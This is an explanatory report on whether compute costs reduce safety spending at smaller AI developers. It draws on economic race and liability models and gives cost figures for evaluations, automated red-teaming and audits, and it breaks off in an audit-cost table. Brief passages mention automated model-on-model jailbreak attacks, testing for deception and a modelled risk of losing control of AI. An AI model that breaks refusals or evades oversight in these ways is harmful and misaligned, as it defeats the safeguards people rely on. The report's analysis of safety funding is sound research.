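# Do computing costs squeeze safety spending at smaller AI developers?

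## What the question asks and why it is hard to answer

Large AI models are the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The companies that develop them spend heavily on compute, which is the computing capacity they own or rent to develop and run the models. In the few cases where outsiders have seen accounts, compute accounts for more than half of all spending. The companies also pay for safety work. They test models for dangerous abilities, have people attack them before release, guard them against theft and monitor how customers use them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can draw on budgets of billions of dollars for compute and safety work. Smaller developers cannot, and the question is whether the cost of compute leads them to fund less safety work than they otherwise would.

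### What a developer spends money on

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, sorts a developer's expenses into R&D compute, inference compute, staff and everything else. Inference compute runs finished models for users, so that bill grows with use. R&D compute pays for developing models, and most of it goes to work the public never sees. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe companies running experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing ideas before committing to them and training models they never release. The final training run, which produces the released model, took between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute spending at the three companies they examined.

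This scheme has no separate category for safety, because safety costs fall under the other categories. A safety researcher's salary is a staff cost. The chips that run a pre-release test count as R&D compute, and a filter that screens customers' messages adds to inference compute. Some compute spending is therefore also safety spending, so it is a little misleading to treat the two as separate budgets, with one growing at the other's expense.

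Safety research competes with a developer's other work for chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a developer that divides one stock of chips among customers, capability research (work that makes models stronger) and safety research. In this model, a chip assigned to safety neither earns revenue nor advances the next model. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its own compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among its various uses. A safety team can therefore run short either because the company lacks the money to hire staff or buy chips, or because it has chips but assigns them to customers or capability research.

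### Which companies count as smaller

In this report, a smaller developer is one that trains its own general-purpose models on a budget far below those of the four giants. The clearest cases are MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, because Denain and Wu put their R&D compute at $141 million and $216 million over a year, against about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France also belong in this group. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are among the nine developers graded in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The index also grades Alibaba Cloud and xAI, but they don't fit the definition well. Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest companies, and xAI, Elon Musk's developer, has had far more capital than a typical startup, so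 thin safety work at either would be weak evidence about companies that are short of money.

A developer with a small budget may still be able to build a strong model. Denain and Wu point out that if most R&D spending goes on exploration, a competitor that learns what worked at the leading companies could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Their data on whether this happens are inconclusive, because MiniMax's spending pattern fits the idea and Z.ai's does not. To the extent that it does happen, a smaller developer can end up with a model that needs much the same testing as a leading company's, but with a much smaller budget for that testing.

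Startups that only build on other companies' models face different choices from companies that train models, so their spending is poor evidence about how those companies spend. A firm selling a legal assistant may pay OpenAI or Anthropic for each use of a model, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run. It pays for compute mostly through usage or server bills, and the upstream developer has already done, or skipped, the tests for dangerous abilities. These firms still have safety duties. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that most people meet AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it rather than build it.

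### The kinds of safety work

Evaluation means running a model on a set of tasks and scoring the results. The most serious evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They need experts to write the tasks and compute to run them, and the amount of compute is growing. Testers told Axios that bigger security tests use so much compute that building good ones is becoming unaffordable. EquiStamp, one of the outside firms that do some of this work, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. Its chief executive said that doing the job responsibly would mean buying information about unpublished software flaws, which is a separate cost from chips and salaries.

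In red-teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can find faults before release. Developers have traditionally paid employees or contractors to do this, but they can also use other models, which shifts part of the cost from labour to computing.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from doing harm when someone asks it to. Developers add some during training, for example by teaching the model to refuse. Others work while the model runs, such as a second, smaller model that checks each answer. Monitoring means looking for misuse or misbehaviour across many conversations, and it needs both compute and analysts who read what the system flags. The cost of monitoring and of safeguards that work while the model runs rises with usage, whereas a test for bioweapons knowledge costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million.

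Security protects the trained model and the company's systems from thieves and intruders. It requires engineers, equipment and outside auditors, but very little AI compute. Alignment research, the attempt to make models reliably pursue the goals that their developers intend, varies most in how much compute it needs. Theoretical work needs little more than salaries and office space, while other projects train and retrain models for months. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that some research agendas need large amounts of compute, either in advance or while models run.

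Developers combine these measures because any one of them can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), produced by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth, with safeguards spread over training, deployment and the period after release. The spending is therefore spread over several departments, which makes the total hard to add up. It also means that a change in the price of compute affects some kinds of safety work a lot and others hardly at all.

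### What would count as a squeeze

People who say that smaller developers "can't afford safety" may mean that these companies spend fewer dollars on safety than OpenAI does. This is almost certainly true, given the difference in budgets, but it shows very little. They may instead mean that these companies spend a smaller share of their budgets on safety. Finding out whether that is true would require knowing what each company spends on safety.

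In this report, a squeeze means that a developer spends less on safety than it would if its compute cost less. This is a causal claim, so showing that safety spending is low, either in dollars or as a share of total spending, does not establish it.

Suppose a developer has a budget of $100 million and spends $60 million on compute and $4 million on safety. Compute prices then fall by a quarter, so the same chips cost $45 million and the company has $15 million to spare. If its managers would spend $1 million of that on more testing, compute costs had been squeezing safety. If they would spend all of it on a larger training run, there was no squeeze, even if $4 million seems small, because the company preferred a bigger model to more safety work.

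Safety spending can fall even when the amount of safety work stays the same, because safety tests also use compute. If half of the $4 million was spent on compute, the same tests would cost $3.5 million after the price cut. A fair comparison values the safety work before and after the cut at the same prices.

Many things besides computing costs could keep safety spending low at a smaller developer. Its managers may think the risks are exaggerated, its models may be too weak to worry about, or its customers may not ask about safety. It may rely on tests that larger companies have published, or the law may exempt it from duties that apply to those companies. Any of these would produce a low share of spending on safety without a squeeze from computing costs. Conversely, a conscientious small company might devote a larger share to safety than Google does and still hold back work that it would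 do if chips were cheaper. Large companies can also run short of compute. In the filing that Gan cites, Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it had.

If computing costs squeeze safety spending at smaller developers, cheap or subsidised compute should lead to some additional safety work. If those developers spend little on safety for other reasons, they will use the same subsidy to build larger models and test them as little as before, which could leave everyone worse off. Nobody can observe the same company in the same year at two compute prices, so the evidence has to be indirect.

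### Why nobody can simply look up the number

There is no public figure for how much a developer spends on safety. Accounting standards require companies to report how much they spend on research and development, but not what the research was for. A company's legal form does not settle the question either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation that must weigh its stockholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, but this duty does not specify an amount to spend on safety.

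Compute spending is much easier to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research, includes the share of R&D spending that goes to compute and rates it as highly feasible to measure. Companies already track R&D costs for budgets and taxes, and can separate compute from labour through ordinary bookkeeping. But an invoice for rented chip-hours doesn't show whether the company used them for a capability experiment or to search for dangerous behaviour. Payroll records have the same limitation when one engineer builds tools for both capability and safety teams.

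Even with a developer's complete internal records, it would be hard to decide what counts as safety spending. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one example. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, its developer trains it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. A few of the examples teach it to refuse harmful requests, such as one for instructions for making a poison. Most of the others teach it to follow instructions and write clearly. The same staff prepare all the examples, and the same chips process them. Refusals are also partly a commercial matter, since a bank does not want a chatbot that will say anything, and customers of every kind stop using one that refuses too much.

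How much of this further training is safety spending? Suppose the small developer from before, with its $100 million budget, spends $2 million on dedicated testing and $10 million on further training. A larger developer with a $10 billion budget spends $300 million on dedicated testing and $500 million on further training. At both developers, a tenth of the training examples concern harmful requests. All these figures are invented.

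| What counts as safety | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated testing only | $2 million (2%) | $300 million (3%) |
| Testing, plus a tenth of further training | $3 million (3%) | $350 million (3.5%) |
| Testing, plus all further training | $12 million (12%) | $800 million (8%) |

The smaller developer's safety spending varies sixfold depending on the definition, even though neither company does anything differently. Under the broadest definition, the smaller developer spends a higher share of its budget on safety than the larger one. A fourth definition, counting only what the developer would save by leaving refusals out, would probably give a figure near the narrowest one, because the developer would run the training anyway.

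What counts as safety spending also changes over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings, began largely as a safety idea. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data-based history of the field, counts 25 research papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the growth to RLHF becoming standard practice and no longer being a safety topic. A company that classed RLHF as safety in 2021 and as product development in 2025 would report a sharp drop in safety spending even though it was doing more RLHF.

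The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research, found no accepted definition of AI safety research, so it wrote its own. Its definition includes robustness, alignment, monitoring and testing under real conditions, and usually excludes general gains in accuracy and most work on privacy. ETO calls the resulting numbers estimates and says there is room for reasonable disagreement. A developer reporting on its own safety work would also be free to choose a definition, and would have a motive to choose a broad one. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes companies presenting advances in general capability as progress on safety by reporting safety scores that rise whenever a model becomes more capable.

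The AI Futures Project ran into this difficulty when it proposed that leading developers devote a minimum share of compute, perhaps eventually 25 percent, to safety research. It expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, and doubts that a regulator, who knows less than the company, could tell the two apart. It would therefore prefer to make the company publish the results and nearly all the code from that compute, so that the regulator doesn't have to separate them. A company that used the compute for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. The group concedes that companies might keep their best methods out of research they have to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant. The proposal also doesn't measure what developers spend on safety today.

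Outsiders have tried counting publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge from titles which of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. This is a weak guide to spending because a blog post counts as much as a research paper, and the fall at Anthropic may only reflect more posts from its product teams, a possibility raised in the analysis itself. The analysis also covers no smaller developers, partly because other developers don't keep similarly organized lists of their publications.

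Companies are not becoming more forthcoming, either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on compute. The developers with the most money are the most likely to answer direct questions. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute grades completed its survey. Z.ai was the only smaller developer among them, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

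## What economic theory predicts

Economic theory offers several explanations for low safety spending at a smaller developer. They make different predictions about how the company would respond to more cash or cheaper chips, and evidence can test those predictions.

### Why the same work takes more of a small budget

Some safety costs are about the same for every developer, while others grow with the amount of compute in use. Take a developer with a budget of B dollars that spends a share c of it on compute. (Compute here leaves out the chips that do safety work, so that no dollar counts twice.) Its fixed safety cost is F dollars, and every dollar of compute brings v dollars of proportional safety cost. The whole safety bill is then F + vcB, and safety's share of the budget is

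F/B + vc

The fixed part, F/B, shrinks as the budget grows, while vc is the same at any budget size. Safety spending comes out of the money left after compute, (1 − c)B, which also pays for staff, offices and marketing. The fixed safety cost takes up F/((1 − c)B) of that money.

The figures below are invented. They assume a fixed cost of $5 million and a proportional cost of 2 cents per dollar of compute.

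| Budget | Compute share | Safety as a share of the budget | Fixed safety cost as a share of what is left after compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 60% | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| $100 million | 80% | 6.6% | 25% |
| $1 billion | 60% | 1.7% | 1.25% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| $10 billion | 60% | 1.25% | 0.125% |
| $10 billion | 80% | 1.65% | 0.25% |

Safety's share of the total budget depends mostly on the size of the company. At the $100 million developer, raising compute from 60 to 80 percent of the budget barely changes that share, but it halves the money left for everything else, so the fixed cost of safety takes a quarter of the remainder instead of an eighth. At the $10 billion developer, the same increase makes no practical difference to how much of the remainder the fixed cost takes.

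These are the costs of doing the same work at each company. If the small developer spent 1.25 percent of its budget on safety, as the largest one does in the table, it would have $1.25 million, a quarter of the fixed cost alone. Spending equal shares would therefore mean much less testing at the small company. So a small developer that spends a higher share than Google isn't necessarily more careful.

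The formula gives the price of the work but doesn't predict whether a company will pay for it. It also assumes that the fixed cost is the same for every company. Whether that is true depends on what tests, auditors and security cost.

### When compute crowds out safety

High computing costs squeeze safety spending only if the company can't raise the money it needs. Suppose customers will pay for a model only if it meets a certain standard, and meeting that standard takes at least K dollars of compute. Suppose also that the company has raised all the money it can. It spends K first, because it has no business without a competitive model, and the remaining money has to cover safety and every other expense.

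Suppose a company has a budget of $100 million and spends $60 million on computing, $5 million on safety and $35 million on everything else. If chip prices rise and computing takes $70 million, the company has to cut $10 million from the other two items. If managers cut both in proportion, safety loses $1.25 million. If they protect the product and sales teams, safety could lose all $5 million. If a large customer insists on safety tests, safety may lose nothing. Even a small cut can do disproportionate damage because evaluations have fixed costs, so a company that is $1 million short may have to drop an entire evaluation.

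An extra dollar of K, the compute spending a company needs to stay in business, reduces safety spending only under three conditions, and evidence can help test each one. First, the company must actually need all of K. A company that could have stayed in business with a smaller model or a narrower market chose the extra compute over safety. Second, the financing constraint must bind, meaning that the company can't raise more money for work its managers consider worthwhile. If the constraint binds, safety spending should rise and fall with cash at companies that are short of it and hardly at all at companies with plenty, a pattern economists have looked for in other industries. Third, the company must cut safety spending before other items, or at least along with them, which should show in what companies cut first when money runs short.

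Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, analyse a related problem in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, each expects to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources can reduce the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number, the firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway, and extra resources increase the risk.

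In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains why a firm might race for something with a negative expected value: a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. If that is right, the financing argument is weakest in a crowded market, where smaller developers operate. However, the result concerns resources for all firms together and doesn't compare a poor firm with a rich one.

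### When extra money goes into more compute

The minimum outlay, K, may not be fixed. What counts as a competitive model depends on what rivals have built, so K rises when they spend more. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* develops a theory of industries that work this way. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest factory that can make the product. Firms choose to incur others, such as advertising and research, because spending more wins customers. Economists call this second kind endogenous sunk costs.

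The effect of market growth on concentration depends on the type of sunk cost. If the only sunk cost is a factory of a given size, a larger market has room for more firms. If firms compete through research, the existing ones spend more on it because there are more sales to win, so the cost of staying in the market rises as the market grows. A few large firms can then keep most of the sales, however large the market becomes. Robinson and Chiang (1996) compared both kinds of market in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* and found support for most of the theory's predictions. In particular, growth reduced concentration less in markets where firms compete through advertising or research.

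AI development looks like a case of endogenous sunk costs. In the earlier example, a developer saves $15 million on compute when chip prices fall by a quarter. If rivals use their own savings to buy a third more chips, the developer has to spend $60 million again to match them, which leaves none of the savings for safety. New investment across the industry could also be spent on matching rivals' compute. But a discount for only one developer lowers its costs without giving its rivals more money to spend.

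If safety spending stayed flat after a general fall in chip prices, that would not rule out a squeeze at individual companies, because they may have spent the savings on more compute to keep up with competitors. A link between heavy compute spending and light safety spending would also need careful interpretation, since fierce competition could cause both. *The Biotechnology Sector*, which applies Sutton's approach to another research-heavy industry, advises similar care in interpreting any link between research spending and market concentration.

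### Other reasons for low safety spending

A small company may neglect safety because it has little to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied people and firms that could cause more damage than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one, because a court can't collect the rest. Shavell shows that under strict liability, where whoever causes harm must pay for it, parties with very few assets take no care, and that above this level care increases with assets.

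If a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, a $2 million testing programme that halves that chance prevents $10 million of expected damage, well above its cost. But a developer with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the tests save it only 1 percent of $50 million, or $500,000. It would skip them even if it had the cash, and so would any developer with less than about $200 million to lose.

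A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take proper care, gives a stronger incentive to test. If the tests count as proper care, running them removes the whole 2 percent risk of a judgment. They are then worth their cost once a developer has about $100 million in assets, so the developer with $50 million still skips them.

Governments can respond by requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy liability insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) points out that such rules can encourage care but may also shut out parties with few assets. Insurance improves care if the insurer can observe how careful its client is, but otherwise weakens the incentive to be careful. An insurer of AI developers would have to judge the quality of their testing. The underlying problem also applies to large developers,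 because the worst accidents could cost more than any company owns.

Competition gives developers another reason to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so being more cautious makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

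When each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, and e ranges from 0, if a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams and e at 1, a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. With five teams, these levels fall to 0.32 and 0.08. If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, so a strong team with a close rival takes large risks.

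This model doesn't include money or compute prices. Weaker teams can take more risks because they are behind, so thin safety work at a smaller developer could reflect its place in the race rather than its finances. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that developers can race without being short of cash. In Gan's model, three competing developers with a fixed safety effort pass through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. Most of the difference comes from the prize for winning. Adding developers makes each one race harder.

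In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model how the price of compute affects a race between AI developers. Each developer buys as much compute as it finds worthwhile and divides it between performance and safety. Developers have no financing constraint, so any effect of the price comes through their incentives. Cheaper compute lets them buy more performance and more safety, but higher performance can make a system harder to keep safe. Whether systems become safer overall depends on which effect is larger.

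Suppose that quadrupling safety compute doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, and quadrupling performance compute doubles performance. A developer that quadruples both ends up safer only if doubling performance, by itself, cuts those odds by less than half. If it cuts them by more than half, the developer ends up less safe despite using four times as much safety compute. Cheaper compute could therefore raise safety spending and still make a disaster more likely.

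In the same model, a modest discount for a single developer can make things worse by intensifying the race. But a discount so large that rivals can't keep up lets the favoured developer stop worrying about performance and put its cheap compute into safety. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many combinations of assumptions, and they don't claim to have proved them mathematically.

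The simplest explanation for low safety spending is that managers think the risk is low. Jensen and colleagues represent this as a belief that safety is easy to achieve and so needs little spending. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the developers' beliefs differ widely, it is better to subsidise the developer that expects safety to be hard. When their beliefs differ only slightly, subsidising that developer often reduces safety.

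The explanations can be compared by asking what a developer with plenty of cash would do, and what any developer would do if it alone received a discount on compute.

| Reason for low safety spending | A developer with plenty of cash | A discount on compute for one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Financing constraint | Pays for all the safety work its managers consider worthwhile | Part of the saving goes to safety |
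| Few assets to lose | Spends more, because it has more to lose | Little change |
| Race with close rivals | Still trades safety for speed | Could go either way, depending on the lead it gains |
| Managers rate the risk low | Still spends little | The saving goes to other things |
| Rivals keep raising their outlays | Puts much of its extra money into compute | Some money may be left over for safety |

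If richer developers were found to do more safety work, either a financing constraint or Shavell's account could explain it, because new investment gives a company both money for tests and more to lose. Studying the effect of a discount on compute would better distinguish the two explanations, because a discount frees money without adding much to what the company could lose. If a cash-rich developer neglects safety, lack of money is not the reason, but its smaller rivals could still be short of money.

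### Dividing chips that a company already has

The financing argument assumes that a company buys compute as it needs it, but a company may sign contracts years ahead, as Anthropic says it does for most of its compute. In that case, more compute for safety has to come from chips that the company has already committed to pay for. Gan models whether a single developer should take those chips from customers or from capability research.

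The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Without intervention, this period lasts 18 months, and the stock of compute doubles every six months. Capability research gets 50 percent of the chips, customers 45 percent and safety 5 percent. The chance of losing control of the AI is 75 percent. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25 percent.

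Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger from then on. It has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A regulator chooses the shares to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, within two limits. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no advance in capability can arrive more than a year late.

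Taking chips from customers for safety work reduces their services immediately but leaves research on schedule. Taking chips from capability research slows it down, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the AI reaches each more dangerous level. It also delays both the finished system and the release of research chips to customers. The better source depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the research is finished, delay causes a large loss, and it is better to take chips from customers. Below that threshold, it is better to take them from capability research.

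In the baseline, moving a constant share of compute from serving customers to safety raises safety's share to nearly 15 percent and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early, when there is less service to lose and most of the danger lies ahead, cuts that chance to 51 percent. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the 51 percent figure by less than one percentage point.

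These results are sensitive to the assumptions. Capability research becomes the cheaper source, however much compute customers could eventually use, if the regulator can take three times as much from customers or if research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that research is the cheaper source. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so research alone may fall below 64 percent. The threshold also depends heavily on how quickly extra compute is assumed to lose its value to customers, a rate that Gan says was chosen, not estimated.

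The model can't show whether computing costs squeeze safety spending at smaller developers. It has only one developer, so it doesn't compare large companies with small ones. That developer has no aims of its own, a regulator sets how it divides its compute, and the stock of chips grows at a fixed rate regardless of price. The model does show why cheaper chips might take time to help a safety team. A developer that has committed to its compute at last year's price saves nothing until the contract ends. If it also has few paying customers, nearly all the extra compute for safety has to come out of its research.

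## What safety work costs

Prices are available for many of the fixed and proportional costs of safety work. Some come from bills researchers paid, and others are estimates by people who do the work. Most leave out the salaries of the staff who choose the tests, read the results and fix the model.

### Automated red-teaming and benchmarks

The cheapest item is automated red-teaming, in which one language model writes attacks on another and other models judge whether the attacks worked. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) reports two such runs at Microsoft, which cost $41.07 against four moderately protected models and $74.78 against two well-protected ones. The two runs took about 15 hours in total. All the money went on fees for using other companies' models, more than half of it for the three models that judged each answer. Testing the finished attacks on one more model costs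 $1 to $3.

Well-protected models cost more to test. The cheaper run found 579 successful attacks at about 7 cents each, and the more expensive one found 258 at about 29 cents each. According to Gautam and colleagues, methods that train a special attacking model need hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). At $2.50 an hour, a typical rental price for a powerful chip, that is a few hundred to several thousand dollars. Any company that trains its own models can afford this. But these runs test whether a model's refusals can be broken, and a model that refuses reliably may still have dangerous abilities that a determined user could reach in another way.

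Measuring a model's abilities requires benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Older benchmarks are sets of questions. Newer ones test agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, and each attempt takes far more computing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine agent benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. That is an average of less than $2 per attempt and about $4,400 per model.

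Costs vary widely around the average. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reports that testing one agent on 50 software repairs costs from $4 to $1,600. A benchmark in which the agent trains models for 75 data-science competitions costs about $5,500, and one in which it reproduces 20 research papers costs about $9,500. *EarlyEval* (2026), which proposes stopping attempts once their outcome is predictable, gives similar figures for software tests. One pass of a standard coding benchmark costs several hundred dollars, and a version with images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models.

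Much of this range comes from the price of running the model under test. Hugging Face gives prices per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) of $75 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A smaller developer whose model is cheap to run pays less for the same benchmark, and it pays for its own chips instead of another company's retail price. The software around the model also affects the cost. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5 percent right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6 percent right.

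All these prices are rough. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compares the costs that a leaderboard reported with costs calculated from the number of tokens used, and finds that they differ by a factor of up to 11.7. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of science tests for agents, partly addresses this problem with a toolkit that applies one frozen price list to every run. Most of the benchmarks measure general ability rather than danger, but an agent that attempts 50 break-ins should use computing on a similar scale to one that attempts 50 repairs of the same length.

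### Why thorough tests are getting dearer

One attempt at a task reveals little about an agent, because the same agent may fail on the next attempt. Hugging Face cites an agent that solved 60 percent of its tasks on a single attempt but only 25 percent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running the nine-benchmark exercise eight times would cost about $320,000 instead of $40,000. Eight runs would cut the random error in an average score by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight.

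Safety testers often need far more repeats than that, because they are looking for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 100, testers need about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it happens once in 10,000 attempts, they need about 30,000. At the average of $1.84 an attempt, these searches would cost about $550 and $55,000. If each attempt is a long task that costs $100, they would cost $30,000 and $3 million.

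The tasks used to test AI models are getting longer because models now finish the short ones. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, times skilled people on the same tasks it gives models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. By February 2026, the strongest models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, compared with $400 for an eight-hour task. It would also be hard to find experienced programmers who can leave their jobs for a month.

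Some tests require expensive materials. EquiStamp, the firm asked for a harder cybersecurity test, would need unpublished software flaws, because a model might already have read about published ones. Its chief executive told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid against him. Ten flaws would cost as much as $1 million before anyone had run the test. They would also need replacing, since a flaw becomes less useful once its discovery is public. One leading developer dismissed the problem, telling him that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but the test would then involve attacking systems without their owners' consent.

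Researchers have found ways to make tests cheaper, but these work best on older question-and-answer benchmarks, where a small sample of questions can rank models almost as well as the full set. One project cut a test of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent, and another cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200. For tests of agents, Hugging Face puts the best saving at a factor of 2 to 3.5, which comes from using only tasks of medium difficulty. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* warns that this selection can make the full test look cheaper than it is. A method that preserves the ranking of models also isn't necessarily suitable for safety work, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can complete one dangerous task can't drop that task, even if it is too hard for most models.

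Cheaper computing eases the pressure on safety budgets. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. A developer whose model is a year behind the best can therefore expect to run last year's tests for much less than the leading companies paid. If it has caught up with them, it needs the new tests and has to pay what those cost now.

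### Tests that need people

Expert red teams cost more than automated ones because specialists must judge whether an answer would really help someone do harm. In 2025, OpenAI built a monitor to block dangerous biology questions to two of its models. Its red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours marking unsafe conversations for the project, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI voegt dreigingsfilter toe aan zijn slimste modellen* (2025). Those hours would cost $50,000 at METR's minimum rate for programmers, and people with training in biological weapons defence probably charge more. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside specialists also run independent evaluations, review the company's methods, and try the model on real tasks from their field.

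Human trials measure how much a model helps a person who means harm, which neither benchmarks nor red teams can do. Researchers split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. One group uses only the internet, and the other also uses the model. The difference between their results shows how much the model helped. OpenAI ran such a trial in 2024 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates.

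The cost of a study with human participants depends on how realistic the task is. At $50 an hour, 100 people working for one eight-hour day would cost $40,000 in pay. Employing them full time in a laboratory for eight weeks would cost $1.6 million, before rent, materials and supervisors. Using fewer participants saves money but makes a small effect harder to detect. To halve the random error, researchers need four times as many people.

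The price of chips has almost no effect on these costs, and neither does the size of the developer.

### Outside evaluators and audits

Developers can let outsiders test a model instead of relying on their own staff, but these testers face worsening conditions, even at the largest companies. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, so they soon reach its usage limit and can't run large tests before release. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed these problems to companies granting access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to "stay on their good side".

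METR is funded by donations, and developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its trial risk assessments, and none of these is a smaller developer. Donors are therefore paying for outside scrutiny of the companies that could best afford to fund it themselves. That is reasonable if those companies build the most dangerous models, but other developers have to pay for outside scrutiny or go without it.

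Some critics doubt that the existing arrangement gives independent results. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points to people who move between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund this field. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about independence and the state of the science. Funding evaluators from another source might address the concern about independence, but someone would still have to pay.

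Evaluators want deeper access, which will probably cost more. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late, because a model can do harm inside the company during development, and much depends on how the company monitors it and responds. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had promised.

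An audit covers more than a test because the auditor also checks how the company makes decisions, protects its systems and follows its own rules. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels and estimate their cost, with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
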